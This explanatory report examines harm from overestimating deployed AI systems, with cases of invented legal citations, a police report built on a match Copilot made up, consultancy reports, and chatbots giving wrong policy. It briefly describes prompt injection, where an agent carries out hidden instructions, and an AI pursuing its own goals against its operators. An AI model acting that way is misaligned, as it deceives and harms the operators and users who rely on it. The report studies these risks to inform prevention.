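# Safety risks from overestimating what deployed AI systems can reliably do

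## What does it mean to overestimate a deployed AI system?

In 2025 West Midlands Police, an English force, wrote a risk report on visiting supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report cited an earlier match against West Ham United that never took place. The match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot. The National (2026) reported that it was part of the force's justification for banning the supporters from a game in Birmingham.

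Overestimating a deployed AI system means believing that it does a task more reliably than it does in the conditions where people use it. This report covers any system that organisations have put to work, from chatbots and legal research tools to hospital software and driver assistance, and the harm that follows when people act on that belief. People can act on the belief without stating it, as when a manager drops a review step. This is usually called overreliance, which means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. The opposite mistake is under-reliance.

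The invented match is an example of a hallucination, which is output from a language model that reads as fact but is invented or unsupported. A language model is software that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that police inspectors found eight inaccuracies in the force's advice and attributed the invented match to AI. Misplaced trust in Copilot therefore explains that error, but far from all of the ban.

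### Capability and reliability

A system's capability is what it can do at least some of the time, usually under test conditions. Its reliability is how consistently and predictably it does the task in actual use, and how bad its failures are. Buyers mostly see capability. A demonstration in which a system drafts a sound contract shows that it can draft one, but not how many of the next hundred will be sound, or whether the worst will have only a typo or be missing a liability clause.

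Two AI systems can be equally accurate but differ greatly in how useful they are. Suppose each reads 90 out of 100 documents correctly. If one fails on all the handwritten documents and no others, an office can send those to a clerk and rely on the system for the rest. If the other fails on an unpredictable ten, somebody has to check all 100. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a weaker one can be very reliable within its limits. When they tested 15 models released over two years, they found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy rose.

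People usually mistake the first property for the second. They need calibration, which means their confidence matches how often the system succeeds. If a lawyer is 80% confident in each of a tool's answers, about 80% of those answers should be right.

### From the developer to the person affected

There are several parties between the people who build a model and the people affected by its errors. The developer builds the model. A vendor, sometimes the same company, sells a product based on it. An integrator, such as a law firm, an airline or a hospital, builds the product into its own service or workflow. A user works with the output, which affects someone who may never use the system.

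The developer knows how it trained the model and how the model scored on tests, but not which documents, customers or patients the model will be used on or with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science, concludes that developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour, foresee its specific failures or show that those failures will not happen. The vendor knows its product and hears complaints about it, but may know little about the underlying model. The vendor also makes most of the capability claims, meaning any statement, product name, score or demonstration that suggests to a buyer what a system can do.

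The integrator knows its own work and the consequences of a mistake in it, but often cannot test the system it has bought. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams that foreign students had taken in Britain. The company classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which runs British immigration, lacked the expertise to validate those results but began cancelling visas anyway. Experts later put the error rate anywhere between 1% and 30%.

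Users see one output at a time and may not know what kind of input the system requires. Las Vegas police ran almost half of one year's facial recognition searches on images classed as unsuitable, which made false matches much more likely. The person affected often knows the one fact that matters, such as that she did not cheat, but knows nothing about the system. People with disabilities in Idaho reported sudden, drastic cuts to their care allowances, and when the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group, asked how the state calculated the amounts, it was told this was a trade secret.

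The error rate in use depends on both the system and the setting, so nobody in the chain has all the information needed for an accurate belief. Information also gets lost within a single organisation. The West Midlands chief constable told MPs that his force had not used AI and that the mistake came from a Google search, and only later conceded that it came from Copilot. Yet someone else in the force had told inspectors plainly where the match came from, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*.

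People can also lose track of where a claim came from as it is passed on. MPs found that the police had given unverified material, some of it AI-generated, to the local panel that advises on safety at events (Eichler, 2026, *MPs urge reform of local decision-making after fan ban review*). Because the AI-generated material was part of a police assessment, the panel had less reason to doubt it than if it had come directly from a chatbot. Clients of consultancies are in much the same position. In October, Stanciuc (2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*) reported that Western Australia was seeking a refund from Deloitte for an AI-aided report on universities that contained fake references and wrong sums.

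In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks anonymously over three rounds. Across nearly all the risks, the experts judged users and affected people the most vulnerable. They gave the most responsibility for addressing the risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models. That division of responsibility suits overestimation less well than it suits dangers a developer can design out, because only the integrator knows the task and decides how much checking to pay for.

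The same experts ranked overreliance eighth when they picked their top concerns but twentieth by severity. The severity scale ran up to catastrophes with over a million deaths, so a harm made up of thousands of separate small errors was unlikely to score high. False information, which includes what AI systems produce by accident, came fifth.

### Counting the errors that get through

A simple model shows how a false belief turns into harm:

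undetected errors = number of uses × error rate × share of errors that checking misses

Suppose lawyers at a firm take 1,000 citations from an AI tool, and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. With the same tool, 2 errors reach a court if the firm's checking catches 90% of them, and 14 do if it catches 30%.

Overestimating the tool leads the firm both to use it on work where its error rate is too high and to check its output less. If the partners believe the error rate is 0.2% when it is actually 2%, they expect 2 bad citations in 1,000 without any checking. They decide that they can accept 2 and cancel the checks, but they get 20.

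A better system can let more errors through if people check it less carefully. Say a new version halves the error rate to 1%, and the staff, reassured, now catch only 30% of the errors instead of 90%. The firm's undetected errors rise from 2 to 7 per 1,000 cases. Halving the error rate helps only if the share of errors that staff miss less than doubles. They missed 10% before, so the benefit is gone once they miss 20%. People monitor a system less closely when it usually works, which psychologists call automation complacency.

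The firm won't easily find this out, either. If checkers catch 30% of the 20 errors in 1,000, they find 6, so the error rate looks like 0.6% instead of 2%. The partners may well conclude that the tool is better than they thought and that the checkers have too little to do. To learn the true rate, someone has to check a sample far more carefully than the daily routine allows, or plant known errors and count how many the checkers catch.

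The formula counts every error equally, even though some do more harm than others. Michigan wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud based on the output of a system called MiDAS. Raji and colleagues write that one of them had to file for bankruptcy and that the state took two years to clear him.

Errors also come in clusters. Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training* relays an NBC News account, based on two unnamed officials, of a hiring tool at the US immigration enforcement agency. The tool flagged anyone with the word "officer" in a résumé as an experienced officer, including people who had only written that they hoped to become one, so recruits with no experience got a shorter training course. An average catch rate would not describe how well reviewers handle errors like these, because a reviewer who noticed the pattern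 could have caught every case and one who missed it would have caught none.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as editing files or issuing refunds, as well as producing text. With agents, the last term of the formula can reach its worst value, because actions can take effect before anyone checks them. If an agent has already issued a mistaken refund, even a diligent review of the log the next morning comes too late to prevent it.

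### Three other ways AI systems do harm

Some harms from AI don't come from overestimation. When a criminal uses a model to write malware, the harm comes from the model working. A government that uses face recognition to track down peaceful protesters does more harm the more reliable the system is. A model that pursued its own goals against its operators' wishes could still be excellent at its assigned tasks.

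A rough test is to ask whether the harm would shrink if everyone involved knew how often the system fails at its task. It would have in the police case, since nobody knowingly cites a match that may not exist, but not in the malware or protester cases. The test is less clear-cut for a model with its own goals, because people who knew about those goals would presumably not deploy it. But people who deploy it unaware of them have misjudged the model's aims, which measuring how well it does the job might never reveal.

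Attacks on a system can also involve overestimation. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them carries them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates such attacks from ordinary reliability failures, which is the sensible default. But if a company connects an agent to its payment system because it believes the agent will ignore hidden instructions, it has overestimated the agent's resistance to attack.

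### Do the systems work at all?

Raji and colleagues argued that many deployed AI products do not work. They narrowed a journalists' database of over 800 AI incidents and controversies to 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself had reportedly caused the harm. They sorted the failures into four groups.

Some AI systems are built for impossible tasks. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to infer criminality from a person's face, but a face does not contain that information. Predicting crime is impossible for the more practical reason that complete data on where crimes happen does not exist. The records depend on where police looked and which victims came forward.

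In an engineering failure, the task is feasible, but the design is bad, the execution is sloppy or a safeguard is missing. The people who built Idaho's care formula had to throw out two thirds of their records because of entry errors and data that made no sense, and they used the rest. In 2014 Nest recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector because the feature that let users silence it with a wave of the hand could also be triggered by accident.

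Post-deployment failures appear only once a system is in use. For example, Google's search engine, which used a language model to process queries, answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do. Raji and colleagues also include deliberate attacks in this group. The last group, communication failures, covers companies that overstate or misdescribe what their products do, such as a start-up whose accounting software relied on human accountants for most of the accounting.

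Communication failures produce overestimation directly. The other groups of failures cause harm through overestimation, since someone had to believe that the face software or the care formula worked before it could hurt anybody. Raji and colleagues selected the 283 cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases show the many ways deployed systems can fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

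Their larger argument is that the debate over AI takes for granted that the systems work. Ethics guidelines focus on how to make the public trust AI and seldom address whether it does what the seller promised. Auditors of hiring software check that it selects enough people from protected groups but rarely mention whether anyone has validated its predictions. In their view, even critics who fear that AI will be too powerful are assuming that it works.

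The last part of that argument has held up poorly as AI has become more capable since 2022. Raji and colleagues called worries about losing control of AI extremely premature and thought that discussions of misuse focused on hype. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats both as serious risks, and cites controlled studies and new benchmarks suggesting that AI systems give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet does. "It doesn't work" is no longer a good general description of AI. Many individual failures have also disappeared as models have improved, and today's models would have little trouble with the word "not" in a question about seizures.

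The rest holds up better, because a stronger model still can't do an impossible task, clean Idaho's records, or give the Home Office someone who can read a validation study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025, and that companies were deploying many more of them as a result. It also found that they still commonly made mistakes on complex tasks, and that no combination of methods yet made them reliable enough for critical uses. The assumption has also become less common among people who write about risk. The report's first edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), already had a separate heading for "product functionality issues", and Raji was one of its writers.

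The biggest change is that the question is now how often a system fails, not just whether it works. Raji and colleagues could treat a product as working or not working, and say that one that does not work has no place on the market. Most systems that organisations now buy work much of the time. This makes them harder to judge than a fraud, because a buyer's good experience with a system is real evidence but not enough to estimate how often it will fail on next month's cases.

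It also makes underestimation more likely than it used to be. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023, caught it inventing a source and never went back is relying on an outdated belief. If clerks doing the same job by hand get 3% of citations wrong (another invented figure), a firm that refuses the tool with the 2% error rate has 30 errors to find in every thousand citations instead of 20.

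## Why do lawyers keep filing citations that AI invented?

Since 2023, real lawyers have been making the same mistake as the hypothetical law firm with the 2% error rate. In June of that year, in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had invented, and set the penalty at $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and then misleading him, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data.

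*Mata* is the case people remember, though eDiscovery Today (2025) points to a ruling eight days earlier about fake citations from someone who had no lawyer. Cases from 2026 differ from the pattern *Mata* suggests, in which a lawyer who knows no better cites a case that a general-purpose chatbot invented. In one, the lawyer used a product from a major legal publisher and every authority in his brief was real. In another, the lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI.

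### How a model makes up a case

A language model writes one fragment of text at a time, using patterns in its training text to calculate which fragments are likely to come next and picking one of them. American case citations have a rigid format (two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, a page number, a year), which models learn very well. The details of a famous case such as *Brown v. Board of Education* appear together so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is also the correct one. The details of an obscure case may appear only once or not at all, but the model can still produce a volume, a page and a year because those usually come next in a citation.

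The way lawyers ask for cases makes this worse. They usually want a case that supports a particular point, and text that states a point of law and introduces authority for it usually goes on to name a case. A language model is therefore likely to name one even if no court has ever decided the point that way, and nothing in the process checks whether the case exists.

### What searching a database first does and doesn't fix

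Legal research companies try to solve this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a database of real law for documents relevant to the question, then gives them to the model along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare this to taking an open-book exam instead of a closed-book one. RAG helps, but both the search and the writing can still go wrong.

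The search can find the wrong documents. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a tool from the publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool cited *Luther v. Locke*, a real but unimportant case that a different judge had decided. The researchers think the search matched the words "judge" and "Luther".

A document can be on the right subject and still not give the law that applies. Most search systems look for similar text, which doesn't show whether a case comes from the right court or whether a later court has overruled it. Lexis+ AI answered one abortion question with a legal standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that no court had overturned, but that case described an older one that the Supreme Court had overruled.

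The model can make mistakes in the writing step even when it has the right document. A court's opinion usually sets out both sides' arguments and the lower court's ruling before the holding, which is what the court itself decided. If the model takes a sentence from the wrong part, it may report the opposite of the holding. Westlaw's research tool stated that the Supreme Court had established a rule about fraudulent loans in *Robers v. United States*, when the court had held the opposite. In another answer, the tool attributed to the court a defendant's argument that a statute was unconstitutional, which the court had rejected. It also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had overturned a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

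A lawyer who clicks on the link in such an answer finds a real case with the right name, which is reassuring but shows little about whether the case supports the answer. Magesh and colleagues consider these errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because someone has to read the case to spot them.

### What the vendors promised and what the tools did

Vendors described RAG in much stronger terms. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, a start-up now owned by Thomson Reuters, wrote in 2023 that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said RAG had cut hallucinations in the company's Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues found that none of the three companies had published clear evidence for its claims.

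A buyer would naturally take the LexisNexis promise to mean that the answers are right, but on a narrow reading it may be true even when they are wrong. The promise covers linked citations, so it holds as long as each link leads to a real document, whatever the document says. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would meet this standard.

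The researchers put together 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing the tools, so that they couldn't pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam courses. Another 70 depended on the court or the date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The team ran the questions in spring 2024 on Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to one of these, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and granted it only after the first results came out.

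The team graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers without citations. Another grader who hadn't seen the scores regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
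|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

The rate in the last row understates how often Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated when it gave a full answer. It did so for fewer than four questions in ten, and close to half of those answers contained a hallucination. The Westlaw figure means that a third of its answers contained at least one false statement, not that a third of its cases were fake. Westlaw's answers also averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for a mistake. The researchers chose many questions to expose known weaknesses, so the rates may not match those in everyday legal work. But the tools did best on the trick questions with false premises and worse on the kinds of question that lawyers really ask.

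All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose OpenAI model the researchers used for comparison. But the two Thomson Reuters tools also answered fewer questions, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. A lawyer who switched from GPT-4 to Lexis+ AI in 2024 could reasonably expect fewer errors but still needed to check its answers.

These results are now two and a half years old. By June 2024, LexisNexis had already released a new version with a more modest slogan, that its promise was "not perfection". beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes a review of such claims by the researcher Damien Charlotin, who found that most vendors had overclaimed and then backtracked, at least implicitly. People still quote the old rates, though. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*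 (2026) uses the present tense when it gives the rate for RAG systems as 17% to 33%.

Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* gives newer figures for general-purpose models. It puts the hallucination rate of GPT-5.1, a late-2025 OpenAI model, at 6.57%, significantly worse than earlier models, and finds no steady fall from one GPT model to the next. If 6.57% is the chance that any one citation is bad, and errors are independent, a brief with 15 citations has a 64% chance of containing at least one bad citation. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

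Neither a 2024 test of old products nor a test of a general-purpose model can show the error rate of the legal products on sale in December 2026. These products are probably better than the 2024 versions, but how much better matters a great deal to a lawyer deciding what to check.

### Real cases, false quotations

John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal court in Kentucky and appealed against his sentence. The judge had raised his offence level because Farris had played a leading role in drug trafficking. Farris couldn't afford a lawyer, so the court had appointed Steven Howe at public expense. Howe had practised for 40 years without facing discipline.

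According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (3 April 2026), Howe had a staff member upload documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, by then a Westlaw product, which produced a first draft of the appeal brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and filed it. He prepared the reply brief the same way. His office had acquired CoCounsel only in August 2025, and he told the judges that he wasn't familiar with it.

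The judges' first clue was the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that didn't appear in the sources cited for them. Those sources, two earlier Sixth Circuit cases and the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines, all exist. The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere, in case Howe had mixed up his references, and found none.

The brief also got both cases wrong. It claimed that the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld it. The court in *United States v. Anthony* did throw out an increase, but over a point about counting that had nothing to do with Farris. The brief quoted that court as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone, though he had conceded that he did both.

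Every one of these errors helped Farris's argument, probably because a model drafting an argument for a minor role tends to write what a sympathetic court would have written. Such errors appear where the real law is least helpful, which is also where a lawyer is most pleased to find support and least inclined to question it.

Howe admitted that he hadn't properly verified the draft. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, took him off the case and referred him to its chief judge for possible discipline. It also sent its opinion to the Kentucky bar. Farris, who had never used CoCounsel, got a new lawyer and new briefs but had to wait longer for a decision. The court didn't decide in that opinion whether his sentence was right.

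The judges held that citing real authorities was no excuse. They wrote that lawyers need to know how a technology can go wrong "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", and cited Magesh and colleagues in support. Nothing in the opinion suggests that Howe had read Casetext's old claim that CoCounsel doesn't make up facts, and the product had changed since 2023. But he spent six hours building on a draft without opening the cases it relied on, which suggests he believed roughly what the advertisement promised.

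### When the firm has a policy

Howe had a member of staff supervise the AI draft. Large firms have more elaborate safeguards, but these can also fail. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, submitted a filing with AI errors despite having a written AI policy, training and a second review. Only the second review could have caught the errors directly, since a policy and training can do no more than remind people to check. But a reviewer has to open the cited cases to catch such errors. Someone who reads a brief for its logic and style will miss a well-made false citation because it looks like the real ones.

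*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar case in Delaware. In January the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, told the court that the other side's brief contained made-up quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer responsible admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with a generative AI tool and hadn't verified the citations. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

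The same lawyer led his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had rules for using AI and had trained over 200 staff. Brinsa reports that the lawyer had to pay $2,500 personally, while the firm escaped sanction. He knew about hallucinations and still didn't open the cases after opponents had told him which ones were wrong, so ignorance can't explain errors like his.

One reason may be that "checking the citations" covers three jobs that take very different amounts of effort. Software can check whether a case exists in seconds, and the Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records. Checking a quotation means searching the opinion for the words. To check that a case supports the point, a lawyer has to read the relevant part of the opinion and think about it. Checking only that the cases exist would have caught the fake ones in *Mata*,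 but every authority in *Farris* would have passed.

Checking each citation properly also uses up the time that the tool was meant to save. If a brief cites 30 authorities and each takes ten minutes to read, it takes five hours to check a draft that the software wrote in minutes. Magesh and colleagues quote a law firm's assessment of AI products, which concluded that the need to verify the output made any gain in efficiency hard to measure. Busy lawyers therefore have a strong incentive to believe that the answers can be trusted, because the tool saves them the most time if that is true.

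### Counting the cases that courts notice

Charlotin, a research fellow at the French business school HEC Paris, started a public database of these cases in April 2025 because he wanted to know whether hallucinations were a problem. It held 149 decisions in early June 2025 and 712 that December, according to Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Charlotin's page listed 1,522 at the end of May 2026. On 23 November, Robert (2026) reported the latest total, 2,334, in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

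Part of that growth comes from Charlotin adding older decisions, so sorting by the year of the decision gives a better idea of the trend. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted 11 American cases in the database for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to 27 July.

Most American entries in the database involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers. When Vaquill AI downloaded the data on 12 October 2026, 885 of the 1,492 American entries (about 59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (about 39%) involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. The database also includes a few judges. Langham counted four in 2025 and four in the first seven months of 2026.

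Only 117 of the database's 587 lawyer entries identify the AI tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers. These counts can't show which tools are safer, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each one without getting into trouble.

The whole database has the same limitation. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He doesn't try to cover fake citations that no court mentioned. Calculating a rate per filing from his count would require knowing how many filings people prepare with AI and what share of the errors judges and opponents notice. Nobody has a good figure for the share of errors noticed, but the number of filings prepared with AI must be large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially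 for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties.

The count has recently begun to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. He also thinks the total is small, all things considered, and that hallucinations are not a major problem.

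He may be right about the tools, but the fall has two other possible causes. One is that decisions take time to reach the database. If Robert's quarterly figures and total come from the same count, the database now has about 1,700 decisions from before June 2026. Charlotin's page listed 1,522 at the time, so roughly one in ten had not yet been added. The latest quarters will presumably grow too, which would shrink the decline but might not remove it.

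The other possibility is that the errors have become harder to see. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Opponents will complain at once about a case they can't find in any database, but they have to read a real case to discover that a filing misrepresents it. If tools stop inventing cases but keep misrepresenting real ones, the count could fall faster than the actual number of errors.

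### Duties, certificates and fines

Lawyers already have a duty to check their filings. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, whatever software produced it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, tells managers at law firms to set clear AI policies and says the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. That is sensible in principle, since checking everything equally would waste effort. But it lets lawyers decide how much to check based on how reliable they think the tool is, and that belief keeps turning out to be wrong.

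Some courts have added their own rules. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one set of court rules, under which filings must include verification that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". The accuracy requirement covers cases like *Farris*. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, required certification for two years from a single firm that it had caught.

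A certificate adds little for lawyers, who already make the same promise when they sign a filing. It could do more for people without lawyers, many of whom have presumably never heard of Rule 11. Testing whether certificates work would require comparing error rates in courts with and without them. Charlotin's database can't provide those rates because it doesn't count total filings.

Penalties for lawyers vary widely. By Vaquill AI's count, the median payment is $3,000 among the American lawyer entries that record one, and the largest is $110,204. Courts have also suspended lawyers, including one in Colorado who blamed a legal intern for his fake citations. He was suspended for a year and a day and served 90 days of it. Several courts have tied the penalty to how the lawyer acted after the fake citations were discovered. *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*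 (Coale, 2026) describes a $2,500 sanction in *Fletcher v. Experian* for fake citations and evasive answers about them. The judges wrote that more candour would probably have meant a lighter sanction. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal judge in Oregon treated a correction much like the one in *Leiske* as a coverup.

Judges are gentler with people who have no lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state courts haven't been imposing big fines on them. That seems fair, but it means the threat of a fine does little to deter the group behind most of the American cases. These people also have the most to gain from AI, which Charlotin thinks has improved access to justice despite the errors, so scaring them off it altogether would be a loss.

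Langham's figures don't clearly show the crackdown she sees in them. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 American cases from 2025, or 19%, and in 58 of the 668 from 2026 up to late July, or 9%. Referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 11% to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases were still open and may have ended in sanctions later, so the true drop may be smaller. Even so, most people whom courts catch aren't ordered to pay anything.

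The risk of losing the case doesn't reliably deter lawyers either. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they are right on the merits.

Sanctions do not seem to have solved the problem, since American cases rose from 11 in the year of *Mata* to 524 two years later. They may have slowed it, because AI use grew enormously over the same period and there might have been many more cases without the fines. But the only decline so far came while courts were fining a smaller share of the people they caught, and the man who keeps the count attributes it mainly to the technology. On this evidence, better tools have probably done more than punishment to reduce citations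 of invented cases, though neither has clearly reduced misreadings of real ones.

### The same failure outside the courts

In court, the opposing side has a reason to check citations. Scientific papers mostly have no such opponent, but researchers measuring the problem can check every reference, not only those that somebody complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, and conservatively estimates that 146,932 references in 2025 alone were to works that don't exist. That is more than one in a thousand of all the references audited, and the rate for 2025 is higher because the audit also covered other years. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of the nonexistent references.

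Consultancies have had the same problem. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) covers a report about AI from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG that contained AI hallucinations.

The best-known example came from Deloitte in 2025. Australia's employment department had paid the firm about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report, a University of Sydney academic noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Neither Deloitte's own review nor the department had caught these errors. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the recommendations still stood. A year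 later, Western Australia was asking Deloitte for a refund over another report.

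## What happens when chatbots and agents act for an organisation?

Deloitte's reviewers missed the invented references, but they did have a draft to review. When a company puts a chatbot on its website, the first person to read an answer is usually the customer. Customers are poorly placed to spot a mistake because they asked about something they didn't know, and they have good reason to trust an answer that appears on the company's own site.

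In the formula for undetected errors, this means that checking misses almost all errors. If a chatbot gets 3% of its answers wrong, the company misinforms 3% of the people who ask, and may not find out until one of them complains. An agent's error is an action, such as deleting a file, and the company may first learn of it from the damage.

### A refund rule that Air Canada didn't have

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page on the same site with the airline's rule that it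 doesn't accept such requests after the trip.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*.

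In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule through the link. Its defence based on its contract terms failed because it never gave Rivers a copy of them.

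Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- **Duty of care.** Air Canada was selling Moffatt a service, so it had to take reasonable care that what it told Moffatt was accurate.
- **An untrue or misleading statement.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's actual policy.
- **Negligence.** Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline couldn't explain why its web page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its site against another.
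- **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know which part of the site was right.
- **Loss.** Rivers accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (People make mistakes too. Rivers's total for the two tickets is C$10 less than their prices add up to, so Moffatt probably got C$10 too little.)

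The decision doesn't establish that the chatbot used generative AI, though the case often comes up in discussions of AI hallucination. Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the kind of chatbot it was. The conversation also took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have typed the wrong rule into a script. The case is therefore not evidence of how often language models invent policies.

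The ruling shows how a tribunal may assign responsibility, and the technology hardly matters for that purpose. Rivers held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. A company that replaces a scripted bot with a language model keeps that responsibility but can no longer read every answer in advance. However, this was a small claim, the airline submitted little evidence, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling. It also doesn't settle what would happen if a company displayed a clear warning or submitted its contract as evidence.

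Air Canada seems to have assumed that the link would make up for a wrong answer. The airline gave the tribunal no evidence that anyone had checked the chatbot's answers against the policy. If the person in charge of bereavement fares had read the chatbot's answer, the case would probably never have happened.

### New York's guide to breaking the law

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to tell business owners about the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" in its press release. Journalists from The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, tested it in early 2024. It wrongly told users that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could discriminate against tenants with federal rent vouchers. It was also wrong about whether shops must accept cash, which the city has required since 2020, and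 it did not give the correct minimum wage.

The mayor at the time, Eric Adams, promised to fix the problems and kept the chatbot online. The Markup (2024) found that the city had added a warning to double-check its answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. The city had built the chatbot to tell business owners what the law required so they wouldn't have to look it up, but an owner who took the warning seriously would still have to look up every answer elsewhere.

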